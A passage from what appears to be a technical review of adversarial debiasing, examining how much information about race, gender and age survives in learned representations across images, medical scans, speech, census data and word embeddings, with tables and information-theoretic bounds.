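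Some of the information reaches the finished text. A classifier that read only the generated summaries identified the patient's recorded race 29.9% of the time, compared with 29.8% for one that read summaries written by doctors. An accurate summary may contain facts that correlate with race, in which case no change to the internal vectors would remove them without changing what the summary reports. Liu and colleagues found broadly similar behaviour with a second language model and a second summarisation dataset. However, both datasets come from the same collection of hospital records, so the classifiers have been tested on new patients but not yet on another institution's notes.

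## Does the same happen with images, speech, tabular data and word embeddings?

Attackers have recovered attributes after adversarial debiasing in images, speech, tabular data and word embeddings. How much information remains varies widely, and studies disagree most about census records. One group could still predict gender from them with almost 90% accuracy, while two others found very little gender information left. Some of the variation comes from the data and some from the tests, since researchers attack different parts of a model, using methods that range from simple clustering to networks of several layers.

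### Photographs of people

The labels on a photograph can reveal a person's gender even when every label is correct. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, pictures of plates show women more often than men, so a model that correctly labels a plate also gives a clue to the person's gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) set out to separate the gender information in correct labels from any that the model adds. They studied models that name the objects in COCO photographs and models that name the activity in photographs from a second collection, imSitu.

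The attacker used by Wang, Zhao and colleagues was a four-layer network that predicted whether a picture showed a man or a woman. They tested it on equal numbers of each, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy when it is given only the correct labels, and model leakage is its accuracy when it is given only the model's output scores. The two are not directly comparable, because the model makes mistakes, and random mistakes make gender harder to predict. The researchers therefore flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and measured dataset leakage again. They call model leakage minus this adjusted dataset leakage bias amplification.

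For COCO, the attacker scored 67.7% on the correct labels, 60.5% on the labels with added errors, and 70.5% on the model's outputs, so amplification was 9.9 points. For imSitu, the three scores were 68.3%, 56.5% and 76.9%, and amplification was 20.5 points.

Balancing the data so that each label appeared about equally often with men and women barely helped. The labels then revealed little about gender (53.2% for COCO and 54.0% for imSitu), but amplification rose slightly on both datasets, probably because photographs contain things nobody has labelled. If children often appear in cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men, a model can learn to associate children with cooking and so predict cooking too often for women.

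An adversary on the last convolutional layer of the image network did better:

| Training | COCO: attacker accuracy | COCO: amplification | COCO: task F1 | imSitu: attacker accuracy | imSitu: amplification | imSitu: task F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.8 | 76.9 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| People blacked out | 64.0 | 5.3 | 41.8 | 63.1 | 10.1 | 22.8 |
| Adversary | 64.9 | 4.6 | 52.5 | 62.7 | 6.6 | 37.9 |
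| Balanced data | 63.2 | 10.4 | 42.9 | 74.8 | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| Balanced data and adversary | 54.9 | 2.5 | 39.0 | 57.5 | 4.6 | 30.4 |

In the paper's best-known result, the adversary reduced bias amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered task performance by 1.2 to 2.2 points. Leakage fell less, with the attacker's margin over chance shrinking by 27% on COCO (from 20.5 points to 14.9) and by 53% on imSitu (from 26.9 to 12.7). Much of the remaining leakage on COCO came from the task, since labels with the same error rate would have let the attacker reach 60.4% accuracy. Even when a black box covered every person, the attacker on the COCO model was right 64.0% of the time.

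These figures probably understate what the debiased layer still contained, because the attacker had access only to the outputs. In the tweet model of Han and colleagues, race was much easier to predict from the last hidden layer than from the final output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues treat any measured leakage as a lower bound, since a better attacker might find more. Changing the attacker's size, however, moved their COCO estimate by only about two points.

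*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) tested the features directly and found more bias left. To control the bias, the Princeton group took a standard set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, and converted some to greyscale, so that five classes were 95% colour and the other five 95% greyscale. Colour stood in for the protected attribute. After ordinary training, a support vector machine, a standard classifier, could tell colour from greyscale pictures by their features with 99.0% accuracy. After adversarial training, its accuracy was still 78.2%. The paper cites this drop as a check that the training had worked, but 78.2% is 28 points above chance.

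The adversary also reduced accuracy on test pictures balanced between colour and greyscale, from 88.5% to about 84%, and made predictions more lopsided between the two. Wang, Qinami and colleagues suggest that the encoder needs some of the information that the adversary removes. To check, they trained a classifier on colour pictures only, so that it had no biased association to learn. A linear attacker could still separate colour from greyscale in its features 82% of the time, so the ability to tell them apart seems to be a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

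The most accurate method on this test, at 92.0%, trained one shared encoder with two separate classifiers, one for colour pictures and one for greyscale, and added up their scores without hiding the attribute. The ranking was similar on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect traits such as smiling and the protected attribute was gender. The adversary lowered average precision from 74.7% to 71.9%, while separate classifiers raised it to 76.3%. Showing the model the rare combinations of trait and gender more often gave a higher score, 77.6%.

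The adversary also increased bias amplification on the celebrity photographs. This does not necessarily contradict the COCO result, because the two papers define bias amplification differently. One measures how well an attacker can infer gender from all of a model's outputs together. The other measures how much more skewed the predictions are than the data for each trait. A model can improve on the first measure while getting worse on the second.

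### Medical scans

Race is a difficult target for bias removal in medical images because nobody knows what the models are detecting. *Reading Race* (2021) showed that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which human experts cannot do. The networks still succeeded when the images were filtered so heavily that the paper's radiologist authors could not recognise them as X-rays. No part of the image or known anatomical difference explained this. The paper warns that selectively removing race may therefore fail. However, an adversary needs only labels and gradients, so it can be trained without knowing where the signal is.

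In *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning*, Correa, Jeong and colleagues (2021) applied the method to race in chest X-rays and mammograms. They reported a smaller racial disparity with task performance preserved, a result that concerns only expressed bias.

In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well sex and age could still be predicted after adversarial training. They started from existing representations of chest CT scans from a lung cancer screening trial, each 1,408 numbers long. They trained a small network to rewrite these vectors while an adversary tried to predict sex and age from the result. They then tested linear attackers on 2,199 patients who had not appeared in training. After debiasing, the attackers' AUROC for sex fell from 0.999 to 0.669, and their average error on age rose from 2.7 years to 4.2. Predictions of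 lung cancer within one or two years were about as good as before.

Zheng and colleagues write that the debiased vectors no longer encode demographic information, but their own figure for sex contradicts this. Age may be closer to being removed. The patients were all between 55 and 74, so always guessing the middle of the range would give an average error of only about five years if the ages were evenly spread, and less if they were bunched together. But both attackers were linear. In the chest X-rays that Kim and colleagues studied, a small neural network could predict sex almost perfectly after the linear information about it had been removed, and a similar attacker might find more in the CT vectors too. Zheng and colleagues did not test race. Other researchers working on chest X-rays subtract the attribute mathematically instead of using an adversary, as Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues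 (2023) do in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*.

### Voices

A speaker-verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person by comparing a vector computed from each. Gender is hard to remove from such vectors, since the pitch and resonance that help to identify a speaker also differ between men and women. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, trained an encoder on recordings of 8,967 people (all in English, despite the title) and used gradient reversal against gender, age group and accent at once. They then trained two kinds of attacker, one linear and one a small neural network. The table gives accuracy in percent:

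| λ | Gender, linear | Gender, network | Age, network | Accent, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 89.7 | 91.0 | 44.8 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 46.6 | 41.2 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 41.2 |
| 5 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

As λ rose, gender became harder to predict, while age and accent became easier for the neural network to predict, in some cases only slightly. Olijslager and colleagues attribute the difference to how the encoder stores each attribute. Gender lies mostly along one direction in the vectors, which gives the adversary a steady signal, while age and accent are more spread out.

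The price was high. Verification had an AUROC of 0.830 at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting, and only 0.621 at λ = 5.

The table has no clear chance level, so it is hard to tell how much leakage it shows. About 80% of the speakers were men, so answering "man" every time would beat both gender attackers at λ = 5, and answering "young" every time would beat every age score in the table. The information may still be there, because the training compensated for the unequal groups, which tends to lower plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy would have settled the question. The paper also gives figures for gender at λ = 0.2 and 0.5, but they match the scores without an adversary exactly, including the error margins, so they are probably a copying mistake.

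A second dataset contains recordings of 1,024 speakers giving commands to a voice assistant. At λ = 0.2, the linear attacker predicted gender with 61.8% accuracy, down from 81.7% without an adversary. The neural network should be able to find anything a linear attacker can, but it scored 53.43%, and it got exactly the same score at every value of λ and with every random seed. The simplest explanation is that it had stopped learning and gave the same answer for every speaker. Someone who had run only the neural network might have concluded that adversarial training had removed nearly all the information about gender.

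### Gene activity

Paul and colleagues took more care than most to train a strong adversary. The adversary in their mouse-age model tried to identify the animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring equipment and the study that the sample came from. Only sex is a protected attribute in the usual sense. The others matter because a model that recognises the study can rely on quirks that will not carry over to a new one. At each training step, they updated the adversary five times and the encoder twice against it, so that the adversary would keep up with the encoder.

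This appeared to work during training, as the adversary's guesses matched the true attributes less and less. Then they trained a logistic regression on the finished representation and recovered all four kinds of attribute to a considerable extent. To establish the chance level, they trained the same classifier on shuffled labels, which is a sound method when groups are unequal. Giving the adversary more weight, up to 50 times the base setting, mostly reduced recovery, but not steadily, and never eliminated it. Logistic regression is about the simplest attacker possible, while the adversary was a deep network with a separate branch for each attribute, so the adversary's size can't explain why it missed what the attacker found.

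### Census and credit records

Edwards and Storkey introduced the method on census records. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested the adversarial method that Xie and colleagues had published a year earlier on two standard datasets. Adult contains census records of 45,222 people, and the task is to predict income, with gender as the protected attribute. German contains records of 1,000 people, and the task is to predict creditworthiness, with age, split into two groups, as the protected attribute.

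They trained new attackers on the finished representations, following the three-layer design that Xie and colleagues had used for their own adversary. Always guessing the larger group gives the baseline:

| Method | Adult: attacker accuracy on gender | Adult: task accuracy | German: attacker accuracy on age | German: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger group | 0.675 | 0.752 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
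| Xie and colleagues (adversary) | 0.888 | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.695 |
| Variational fair autoencoder (no adversary) | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.717 | 0.720 |
| Moyer and colleagues (no adversary) | 0.776 | 0.842 | 0.698 | 0.710 |

On Adult, the attacker still predicted gender 21 points better than the baseline after adversarial training, although the built-in adversary could not predict it well. The same pattern appeared with race in the sentiment tweets. On German, the margin was nearly 9 points, but that figure is much less certain because the whole dataset has only 1,000 people, and the debiased model was no better at judging credit than a constant guess. There are no attacker scores for a model without debiasing, so the table doesn't show how much the adversary removed.

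Methods that don't use an adversary can also leave gender information behind. On the Adult dataset, the variational fair autoencoder, which pushes the average representations of the two groups together, left almost as much as the adversary did. Moyer and colleagues' method, which directly penalises an estimate of the shared information, did best but still left 10 points.

Xie and colleagues reported much lower leakage for their method. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce that result and say they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker. They also found that the encoder and adversary tended to get stuck during training, so a better-tuned run might leak less.

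Two later papers report success with adversaries on the same census records. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019) splits the representation into two parts and uses only one of them for the task. An attacker on that part predicted gender with 0.67 accuracy, no better than always guessing the larger group. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) reports almost no leakage on Adult, with a task accuracy of about 84%. It attributes this to gender and the task label being almost uncorrelated in these data, which would let an encoder discard one and keep the other. Adversarial training can still fail to remove gender, however, as Moyer and colleagues found on the same dataset.

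The two papers' results on the German dataset are even harder to compare, because the protected attributes evidently differ. The 2021 paper reports an attacker accuracy of 80.1% and treats it as chance, because the larger group makes up about 81% of its data. Moyer and colleagues report nearly the same accuracy, 81.1%, but treat it as a leak, because their larger group makes up 72.5%.

### Word embeddings

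A word embedding gives each word a fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. The bias is in the vectors themselves, since "nurse" ends up closer to "she" and "captain" closer to "he", and there is no person whose gender an attacker could guess. The usual measure subtracts the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" to get a gender direction, then calculates how far each word lies along it. Some debiasing methods remove the component along this direction from words that ought to be neutral.

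Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that debiasing word embeddings hides gender bias without removing it, because words that previously leaned towards the same gender are still close together. "Nurse" may now be equally far from "he" and "she", but its neighbours are still "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They tested two methods. One, from 2016, subtracts the gender direction from finished vectors. The other, from 2018, trains new vectors and tries to confine gender to a single coordinate, which users can then delete.

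The clustering test used the 500 words that leaned most strongly towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most strongly towards "she". The k-means algorithm then sorted the 1,000 debiased vectors into two groups by distance alone. If the bias were gone, the groups should match the words' former leanings about 50% of the time. They matched 92.5% of the time for the 2016 method and 85.6% for the 2018 one, compared with 99.9% and 100% before debiasing.

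A second test measures how closely a word's original bias correlates with the number of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. Debiasing lowered this correlation only from 0.741 to 0.686 with the 2016 method and from 0.773 to 0.736 with the 2018 one. In a third test, a support vector machine trained on 1,000 strongly biased words classified 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time on the 2016 vectors and 96.5% on the 2018 ones, compared with more than 98% for both before debiasing.

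Neither method uses an adversary. Zhang and colleagues had also applied adversarial debiasing to word embeddings, targeting the same gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg wrote in a footnote that they expected similar results for this method but had not checked.

In *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, Kenna (2021) checked whether bias remains, on a very small scale. Kenna trained the embeddings on a single book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, which gave vectors for 1,312 words. In one version Kenna subtracted the gender direction, and in another Kenna continued training against an adversary that tried to predict each word's position along that direction.

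| Embedding | Clusters matching former bias | Correlation with neighbours' bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 99.4% | 0.884 |
| Gender direction subtracted | 88.9% | 0.693 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 66% | 0.431 |

The adversary did much better on both tests, contrary to the footnote's prediction. Its advantage probably comes from retraining, which can move every word relative to every other, while subtraction leaves most distances as they were. But moving every word could also damage the vectors. Kenna does not report whether the retrained vectors still represented meaning well, and vectors that had only become noisier would also score well on both tests. Kenna also left out the third test, the only one with a trained attacker. This matters because on the 2018 vectors the trained attacker found more than clustering did, even though its words were less strongly biased on average. As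 Kenna acknowledges, one short book is little evidence about embeddings trained on billions of words.

### How much depends on the attacker

Putting the results that have a score before and after debiasing on one scale gives a rough comparison. The margin is the number of points above 50, for accuracy or for AUROC times 100:

| Data and attribute | Attacker | Margin before | Margin after | Share removed |
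|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO outputs, gender | Four-layer network | 20.5 | 14.9 | 27% |
| Small pictures, colour | Support vector machine | 49.0 | 28.2 | 42% |
| imSitu outputs, gender | Four-layer network | 26.9 | 12.7 | 53% |
| Sentiment tweets, race | One hidden layer | 14.5 | 6.0 | 59% |
| CT scans, sex | Linear | 49.9 | 16.9 | 66% |
| Words in one book, gender | Clustering without labels | 49.4 | 16.0 | 68% |

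The adversary removed between a quarter and two thirds of the margin, with no obvious pattern by type of data. The two best results were measured with a linear attacker and with clustering, the two weakest tests in the table. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the datasets differ in more than data type.

Tests of the variational fair autoencoder give a cleaner comparison because they use the same data. Its inventors had measured leakage with logistic regression, and Moyer and colleagues got the published result when they also used logistic regression on the census records. When they gave the attacker hidden layers, it predicted gender from the method's output far better, with up to 88% accuracy.

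## Why can the adversary fail while information remains, and do stronger adversaries help?

If the adversary performs at chance, then one classifier, at one point in training, could not predict the attribute from the representation, but the representation may still encode it. Training rewards the encoder whenever the adversary's loss rises, which happens both when the encoder removes information and when the adversary gets worse at using it. Stronger adversaries often reduce leakage, but their guarantees mostly assume an adversary that can detect any remaining information.

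### What the adversary's loss measures

Let *A* be the protected attribute and *Z* the representation. (In Elazar and Goldberg's formulas, *z* was the attribute.) Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. An attribute with two equally common values has an entropy *H(A)* of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin flip. The conditional entropy *H(A|Z)* is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the representation and makes perfect use of it. The difference is the mutual information:

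$$I(Z;A) = H(A) - H(A|Z)$$

If the mutual information is zero, the representation and the attribute are independent, and no classifier can beat chance. If the attribute is binary and balanced, mutual information of 1 bit means the representation determines it exactly.

For an ordinary encoder, nobody can compute *H(A|Z)* directly, because it depends on the true probability *p(A|Z)* of each attribute value given each vector. The adversary supplies an estimate of that probability, *r(A|Z)*. Its average cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

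$$L(r) = E[-\log_2 r(A|Z)] = H(A|Z) + E\big[KL(p(A|Z)\,\|\,r(A|Z))\big]$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the adversary's estimate is from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agree. The split follows from writing −log *r* as −log *p* + log(*p*/*r*) and averaging each piece. Putting it into the definition of mutual information gives

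$$I(Z;A) = \big[H(A) - L(r)\big] + E\big[KL(p\,\|\,r)\big]$$

Only the part in square brackets is observable during training. Since the KL term cannot be negative, that part is a lower bound on the information about the attribute in the representation. For a balanced attribute, if the adversary's loss is 0.97 bits, at least 0.03 bits remain. A loss of 1 bit, the same as a coin flip, gives a lower bound of zero, so the representation might contain no information about the attribute, or it might contain the whole attribute in a form that this adversary cannot decode.

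Adversarial debiasing trains the encoder to raise *L(r)*. The encoder can do this by raising *H(A|Z)*, which removes information about *A* from *Z*, or by raising the KL term, which makes the adversary's estimate worse but leaves the information in place. Both count equally in the objective.

Moyer and colleagues set out this argument in 2018. They write *H(A|Z)* as the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, and note that adversarial training would minimise the mutual information if the adversary always reached that minimum. They explain that some encoders defeat their own adversary and then leak to a new one because a weak or badly trained adversary can send the encoder poor gradients. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, add that the gap between the bound and the true information can be arbitrarily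 large when the set of possible adversaries is limited, as it always is in practice. An attacker that fails on a finished representation likewise gives only a lower bound on the information that remains.

To make something small, one would rather push down an upper bound. Moyer and colleagues found one that needs no adversary. The encoder computes *Z* from the input *X* alone, possibly with some random noise, so *Z* can contain information about *A* only through *X*. It follows that

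$$I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;X|A) \le I(Z;X) - H(X|A) + E[-\log_2 q(X|Z,A)]$$

Here *q* is a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the input from the representation and the attribute together. The first term penalises the representation for everything it contains about the input, and the last penalises poor reconstruction. Because the decoder already receives the attribute, storing it in *Z* as well increases the first penalty without reducing the last. A bad decoder makes the bound too high, which overstates how much information about the attribute remains in *Z*, whereas a bad adversary leads to an underestimate.

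The term *H(X|A)* is an unknown constant. Training can ignore it, but without it nobody can tell how many bits remain, and a lower value of the bound may still be well above zero. On the census records, the method left an attacker 10 points above the baseline. Gupta and colleagues also found the decoder limiting, since good reconstruction requires keeping most of the information in the data. They replaced it with an estimate that compares matching and non-matching pairs of inputs and representations. However, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* that this estimate tends to understate the information about the attribute, so the supposed upper bound can fail.

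### An attribute that a logistic adversary cannot find

A small example shows how large the gap can get. Let *u* and *a* be independent and each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half. The attribute is *a*, and the encoder outputs two numbers, *z* = (*u*, *u*·*a*). Four cases are equally likely:

| *u* | *a* | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
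| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The product of the coordinates always equals *a*, so the representation contains the full bit of information about *a*. But neither coordinate alone helps predict *a*, and the average vector is (0, 0) in both groups.

A logistic adversary computes a score *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *b* and turns it into a probability. For the two cases with *a* = +1, the scores are *b* plus and minus (*w*₁ + *w*₂). For the two with *a* = −1, they are *b* plus and minus (*w*₁ − *w*₂). The logistic loss is a convex function of the score, so the average loss at two points equally far on either side of *b* is never lower than the loss at *b* itself. Any nonzero weight therefore raises the adversary's loss. The loss is lowest when both weights and *b* are zero, which gives every case a probability of one half and a loss of 1 bit. The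 lower bound is then 0, the true information is 1 bit, and the KL term accounts for all of the difference. With both weights at zero, the gradient passed back to the encoder is also zero, so adversarial training does not push the encoder to remove the attribute.

Judging linear adversaries by accuracy instead of log loss would have revealed the secret, because the rule "guess +1 only if both coordinates are +1" is linear and correct in three of the four cases. Logistic training does not find this rule because any logistic model that follows it has a log loss above 1 bit.

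An adversary with a hidden layer can compute the product, so a larger adversary solves this case. But the construction extends to any number of coordinates. With ten, the attribute can be the product of all of them while any nine give no information about it. Gupta and colleagues cite the two-coordinate pattern, known as exclusive-or, as the classic case of variables that are informative only in combination. This is an extreme case, and there is no evidence that trained encoders store attributes in exactly this way. Milder nonlinear storage does occur, as with patients' sex in the chest X-rays that Kim and colleagues studied.

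### How much information does 56% accuracy imply?

An attacker's accuracy can be converted into a minimum number of bits. Suppose the attribute is balanced and the attacker guesses correctly with probability *q*. The guess comes from the representation, so it cannot contain more information about the attribute than the representation does. Once the guess is known, the remaining uncertainty is at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *q*, so

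$$I(Z;A) \ge 1 - h(q), \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The table applies this to some of the results on debiased text models. The last column shows how far apart the two groups' selection rates would be if someone used the attacker's guess as the decision.

| Result after debiasing | Attacker's accuracy | Information, at least | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 0 bits | 0 points |
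| Race, sentiment tweets, LSTM | 56.0% | 0.010 bits | 12 points |
| Race, mention tweets, LSTM | 63.1% | 0.050 bits | 26 points |
| Dialect, hate-speech tweets, BERT | 84.5% | 0.378 bits | 69 points |

With only a hundredth of a bit of information about group membership, a classifier could select one group 12 percentage points more often than the other. A classifier trained for another purpose would usually produce a smaller gap than one that copies the attacker's predictions.

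The true values can be far higher than these minimums. Suppose a representation reveals race with certainty for 12% of people and gives no information about the other 88%. The best attacker would be right for the 12% and for half of the rest, which is 56% overall. The representation would contain 0.12 bits, more than eleven times the minimum in the table. The gap arises because accuracy doesn't reflect how confident each guess should be, and the conversion assumes the least informative pattern of errors. The tweet data may be closer to the uneven case, since some tweets contained telling phrases that almost every attacker picked up.

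A better attacker can also raise the lower bound at any time. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy of 49.0% implies at least 0.0003 bits, and the attacker's 56.0% implies at least 0.010. These figures are consistent because both are lower bounds on the same quantity. Sampling error matters when the margin is this small. With about 10,000 test tweets, the 56.0% is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, and an accuracy of 55% would imply a minimum of only 0.007 bits.

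### Why the adversary falls behind

The adversary and the attacker in that experiment were identical networks, but an attacker trains on a frozen representation until it stops improving, whereas an adversary has to learn from one that changes at every step. Gupta and colleagues note that most methods give the adversary only one or a few gradient steps to adapt to each change. Its loss is therefore a poor estimate of what even a network of its own size could achieve.

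For this reason, *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) treats an adversary's failure as evidence that the information has been removed only if the adversary still fails after further training on the frozen representation.

Moyer and colleagues suggested "over-training" the adversary to bring its gradient closer to that of the best possible adversary, but extra updates did not prevent leakage in the mouse-age model. Paul and colleagues suggest that the leakage may be due to limited adversary capacity or to attributes that are correlated with the prediction target. Limited capacity fits poorly with the success of a plain logistic regression.

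Roy and Boddeti (2019) and Jaiswal and colleagues (2020) each reported that their adversarial method removed gender almost completely. Gupta and colleagues tested both methods on the Adult census records. When they trained a classifier with the adversary's architecture directly on the finished representations, it could not predict gender at all. After they rescaled each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a routine step before training a classifier, the same classifier could predict gender.

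Because rescaling is reversible, it added no information and only made the existing information easier for gradient training to find. The information could have been hard to find because of its small scale. If an encoder stores gender as a difference of 0.001 in one coordinate, a classifier needs a weight in the thousands to use it, and training that starts from small weights may stop long before reaching one. The 2020 method had updated its adversary ten times for each update of the rest of the model, so a shortage of steps doesn't fully explain the failure. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, to the 2019 method's adversary made little difference either. Gupta and colleagues concluded that adversarial methods may only "obfuscate" the attribute.

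This weakens every report of an attacker performing at chance, including those that used a fresh attacker as large as the adversary. An attacker trained without first rescaling the vectors is weaker than it could easily have been.

Adversarial training can leave group information in a representation even when the task doesn't need it. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) showed this in *Fair Normalizing Flows* with an artificial problem that has a known solution. The points in one group cluster around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and those in the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label is 1 if a point's two coordinates have the same sign. If the encoder reverses both signs for the second group, the groups overlap exactly, and the sign of the first coordinate still gives the label almost perfectly. The encoder received the group as an input, so it could have learned this rule. But in adversarial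 training with 100 random seeds, it rarely reached a representation from which the group could be guessed correctly only half the time. Balunović and colleagues attribute the failures to the optimisation, which can get stuck at saddle points, and to the fixed family of adversaries.

The choice of later classifier also matters, because a representation that looks fairly safe with a simple classifier can produce much larger demographic parity gaps with a flexible one. Gupta and colleagues scored how well methods trade accuracy against demographic parity on the census data, where a higher score is better. The adversarial method of Madras and colleagues scored 0.235 when the later classifier was a logistic regression, 0.105 when it was a network with two hidden layers and 0.089 when it was a random forest.

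Zhang and colleagues called adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", because wrong settings made it diverge quickly. They also suggested that a very simple adversary is enough when both the prediction and the attribute are discrete, however complex the predictor. This is plausible for their method because the adversary receives only the prediction and sometimes the true label. If each has two possible values, the adversary has at most four cases to learn and can learn them completely. This reasoning doesn't extend to an adversary that receives a vector of 300 numbers, which has too many possible values to learn case by case.

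### When the encoder gains from wrong answers

Another flaw of gradient reversal is that it rewards the encoder more for making the adversary confidently wrong than for making it guess. The adversary's loss is 1 bit if it always gives the correct group a probability of 0.5, but 3.3 bits if it always gives it 0.1. An adversary can be consistently wrong only if the representation contains the attribute. Reversing the answers of a classifier that is right 40% of the time produces one that is right 60% of the time, and the conversion to bits gives the same minimum for both.

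An adversary that keeps training will eventually correct itself, but the encoder can then gain by changing the code again. The two may repeat this cycle without removing any information.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues observed the problem while developing Adversarial Scrubber, the BERT-based method tested on the Twitter collections. One of its two penalties lowers the probability the adversary gives to the correct group. When there were only two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the wrong one, and a new attacker could still recover the attribute. So they kept this penalty only for a dataset with three gender labels.

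Their main penalty rewards the encoder when the adversary's output has high entropy, meaning that its probability is spread evenly over the groups. The reward is largest at an even split, so training no longer pushes the encoder past chance to reverse the adversary's answers. The KL term remains, because one adversary can give an even split for a vector from which a better adversary could predict the attribute. The 2019 method that leaked after rescaling also maximised entropy.

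### Adversarial Scrubber on eight datasets

Adversarial Scrubber includes a proof that training converges without leaking the protected attribute. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is a convex function of its weights, that training converges, and that the adversary is strong enough to predict the attribute as well as possible. A network with hidden layers generally breaks the convexity assumption, and adversarial training is not guaranteed to converge. The proof depends mostly on the assumption about strength. If the adversary's probabilities were the best possible, its KL term would be zero and its loss would measure the remaining information exactly, so the original 2018 method would have no blind spot either.

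In the experiments, the adversary was a single-layer network. The attacker was the standard neural-network classifier from the scikit-learn software library with its default settings, which means one hidden layer of 100 units. The table shows the attacker's F1 score on the scrubber's output, next to its score on BERT trained for the task alone:

| Dataset and attribute | Random guessing | No adversary | After scrubbing |
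|---|---|---|---|
| Funpedia, gender (three labels) | 33.3 | 51.0 | 29.8 |
| Wizard, gender | 50.0 | 67.4 | 54.7 |
| ConvAI2, gender | 50.0 | 72.8 | 56.0 |
| LIGHT, gender | 50.0 | 75.3 | 52.8 |
| OpenSub, gender | 50.0 | 70.2 | 40.7 |
| Biographies, gender | 50.0 | 62.3 | 57.1 |
| Sentiment tweets, race | 50.0 | 81.7 | 58.2 |
| PAN16 tweets, gender | 50.0 | 68.6 | 48.6 |
| PAN16 tweets, age | 50.0 | 59.0 | 50.5 |

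The first five datasets are collections of dialogue, and the attribute is the gender of the person being discussed. Scrubbing lowered the score in every row, often by a lot, and usually reduced task performance only slightly. The paper describes the results as near random throughout. This description is fair for LIGHT and PAN16 but generous for race, where the score of 58.2 is above the 56.0% accuracy that first made leakage a concern. The Wizard score is based on only about 100 test examples.

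The scores below random could mean that the attacker was systematically wrong, which would be a leak. They could also mean that it gave nearly everyone the same label, which lowers F1 while accuracy stays close to chance.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the best results are sensitive to the choice of data. Using the PAN16 tweets labeled for both age and gender, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained one model against age and another against gender. The attacker scored 61.5 on age with the first model and 64.2 on gender with the second, compared with 50.5 and 48.6 in the table, although only the selection of tweets differed. A model trained against both attributes at once did better, with attacker scores of 53.8 for age and 54.4 for gender, possibly because the two are correlated and each adversary helps with the other's target.

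The default attacker may also have been too weak. On biographies, it predicted gender from BERT with an F1 of 99.2 before task training, but only 62.3 after ordinary training for the occupation task. Other researchers' attackers reached 98.0% accuracy on gender from BERT trained for the same task. The models and training were not identical, but the gap is large enough that the default attacker may have missed most of the gender information.

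Because attacker accuracy is unreliable, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues added a second measure, minimum description length. This measures how few bits it takes to send the attribute labels to someone who also has the representations. The sender trains a classifier on a small part of the data, uses its probabilities to encode the next part, retrains on everything sent so far, and repeats. The easier the attribute is to learn from the representations, the shorter the message. For race in tweets, the length rose from 1.06 bits per label without an adversary to 1.75 after scrubbing, assuming the paper reports kilobits.

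However, writing each label as a plain 0 or 1 would take only 1 bit. Both attackers therefore did worse than a coin flip by this measure, even though the one without an adversary had an F1 of 81.7, so they must often have been confident and wrong. A message length is a sum of log losses, so it too combines the remaining uncertainty with the attacker's own errors. A longer message does not by itself show that information has been removed.

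### Adversaries that have to differ

The members of an ordinary ensemble, such as Elazar and Goldberg's, may all miss the same information. Han and colleagues tried to prevent this with an extra penalty. Each of their adversaries is a three-layer network that computes its own hidden features. The penalty grows with the overlap between the hidden features of each pair of adversaries and is zero when the features are orthogonal, meaning that they point in unrelated directions.

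They tested this on the skewed race and sentiment tweets, with the DeepMoji encoder frozen and ten runs per method. The table shows how far apart the two groups were in the share of happy tweets and the share of sad tweets that the model classified correctly, in percentage points:

| Training | Gap on one label | Gap on the other | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 31.8 | 48.4 | 71.6% |
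| One adversary | 13.0 | 28.6 | 74.3% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 12.0 | 31.8 | 74.1% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 8.4 | 24.7 | 74.5% |
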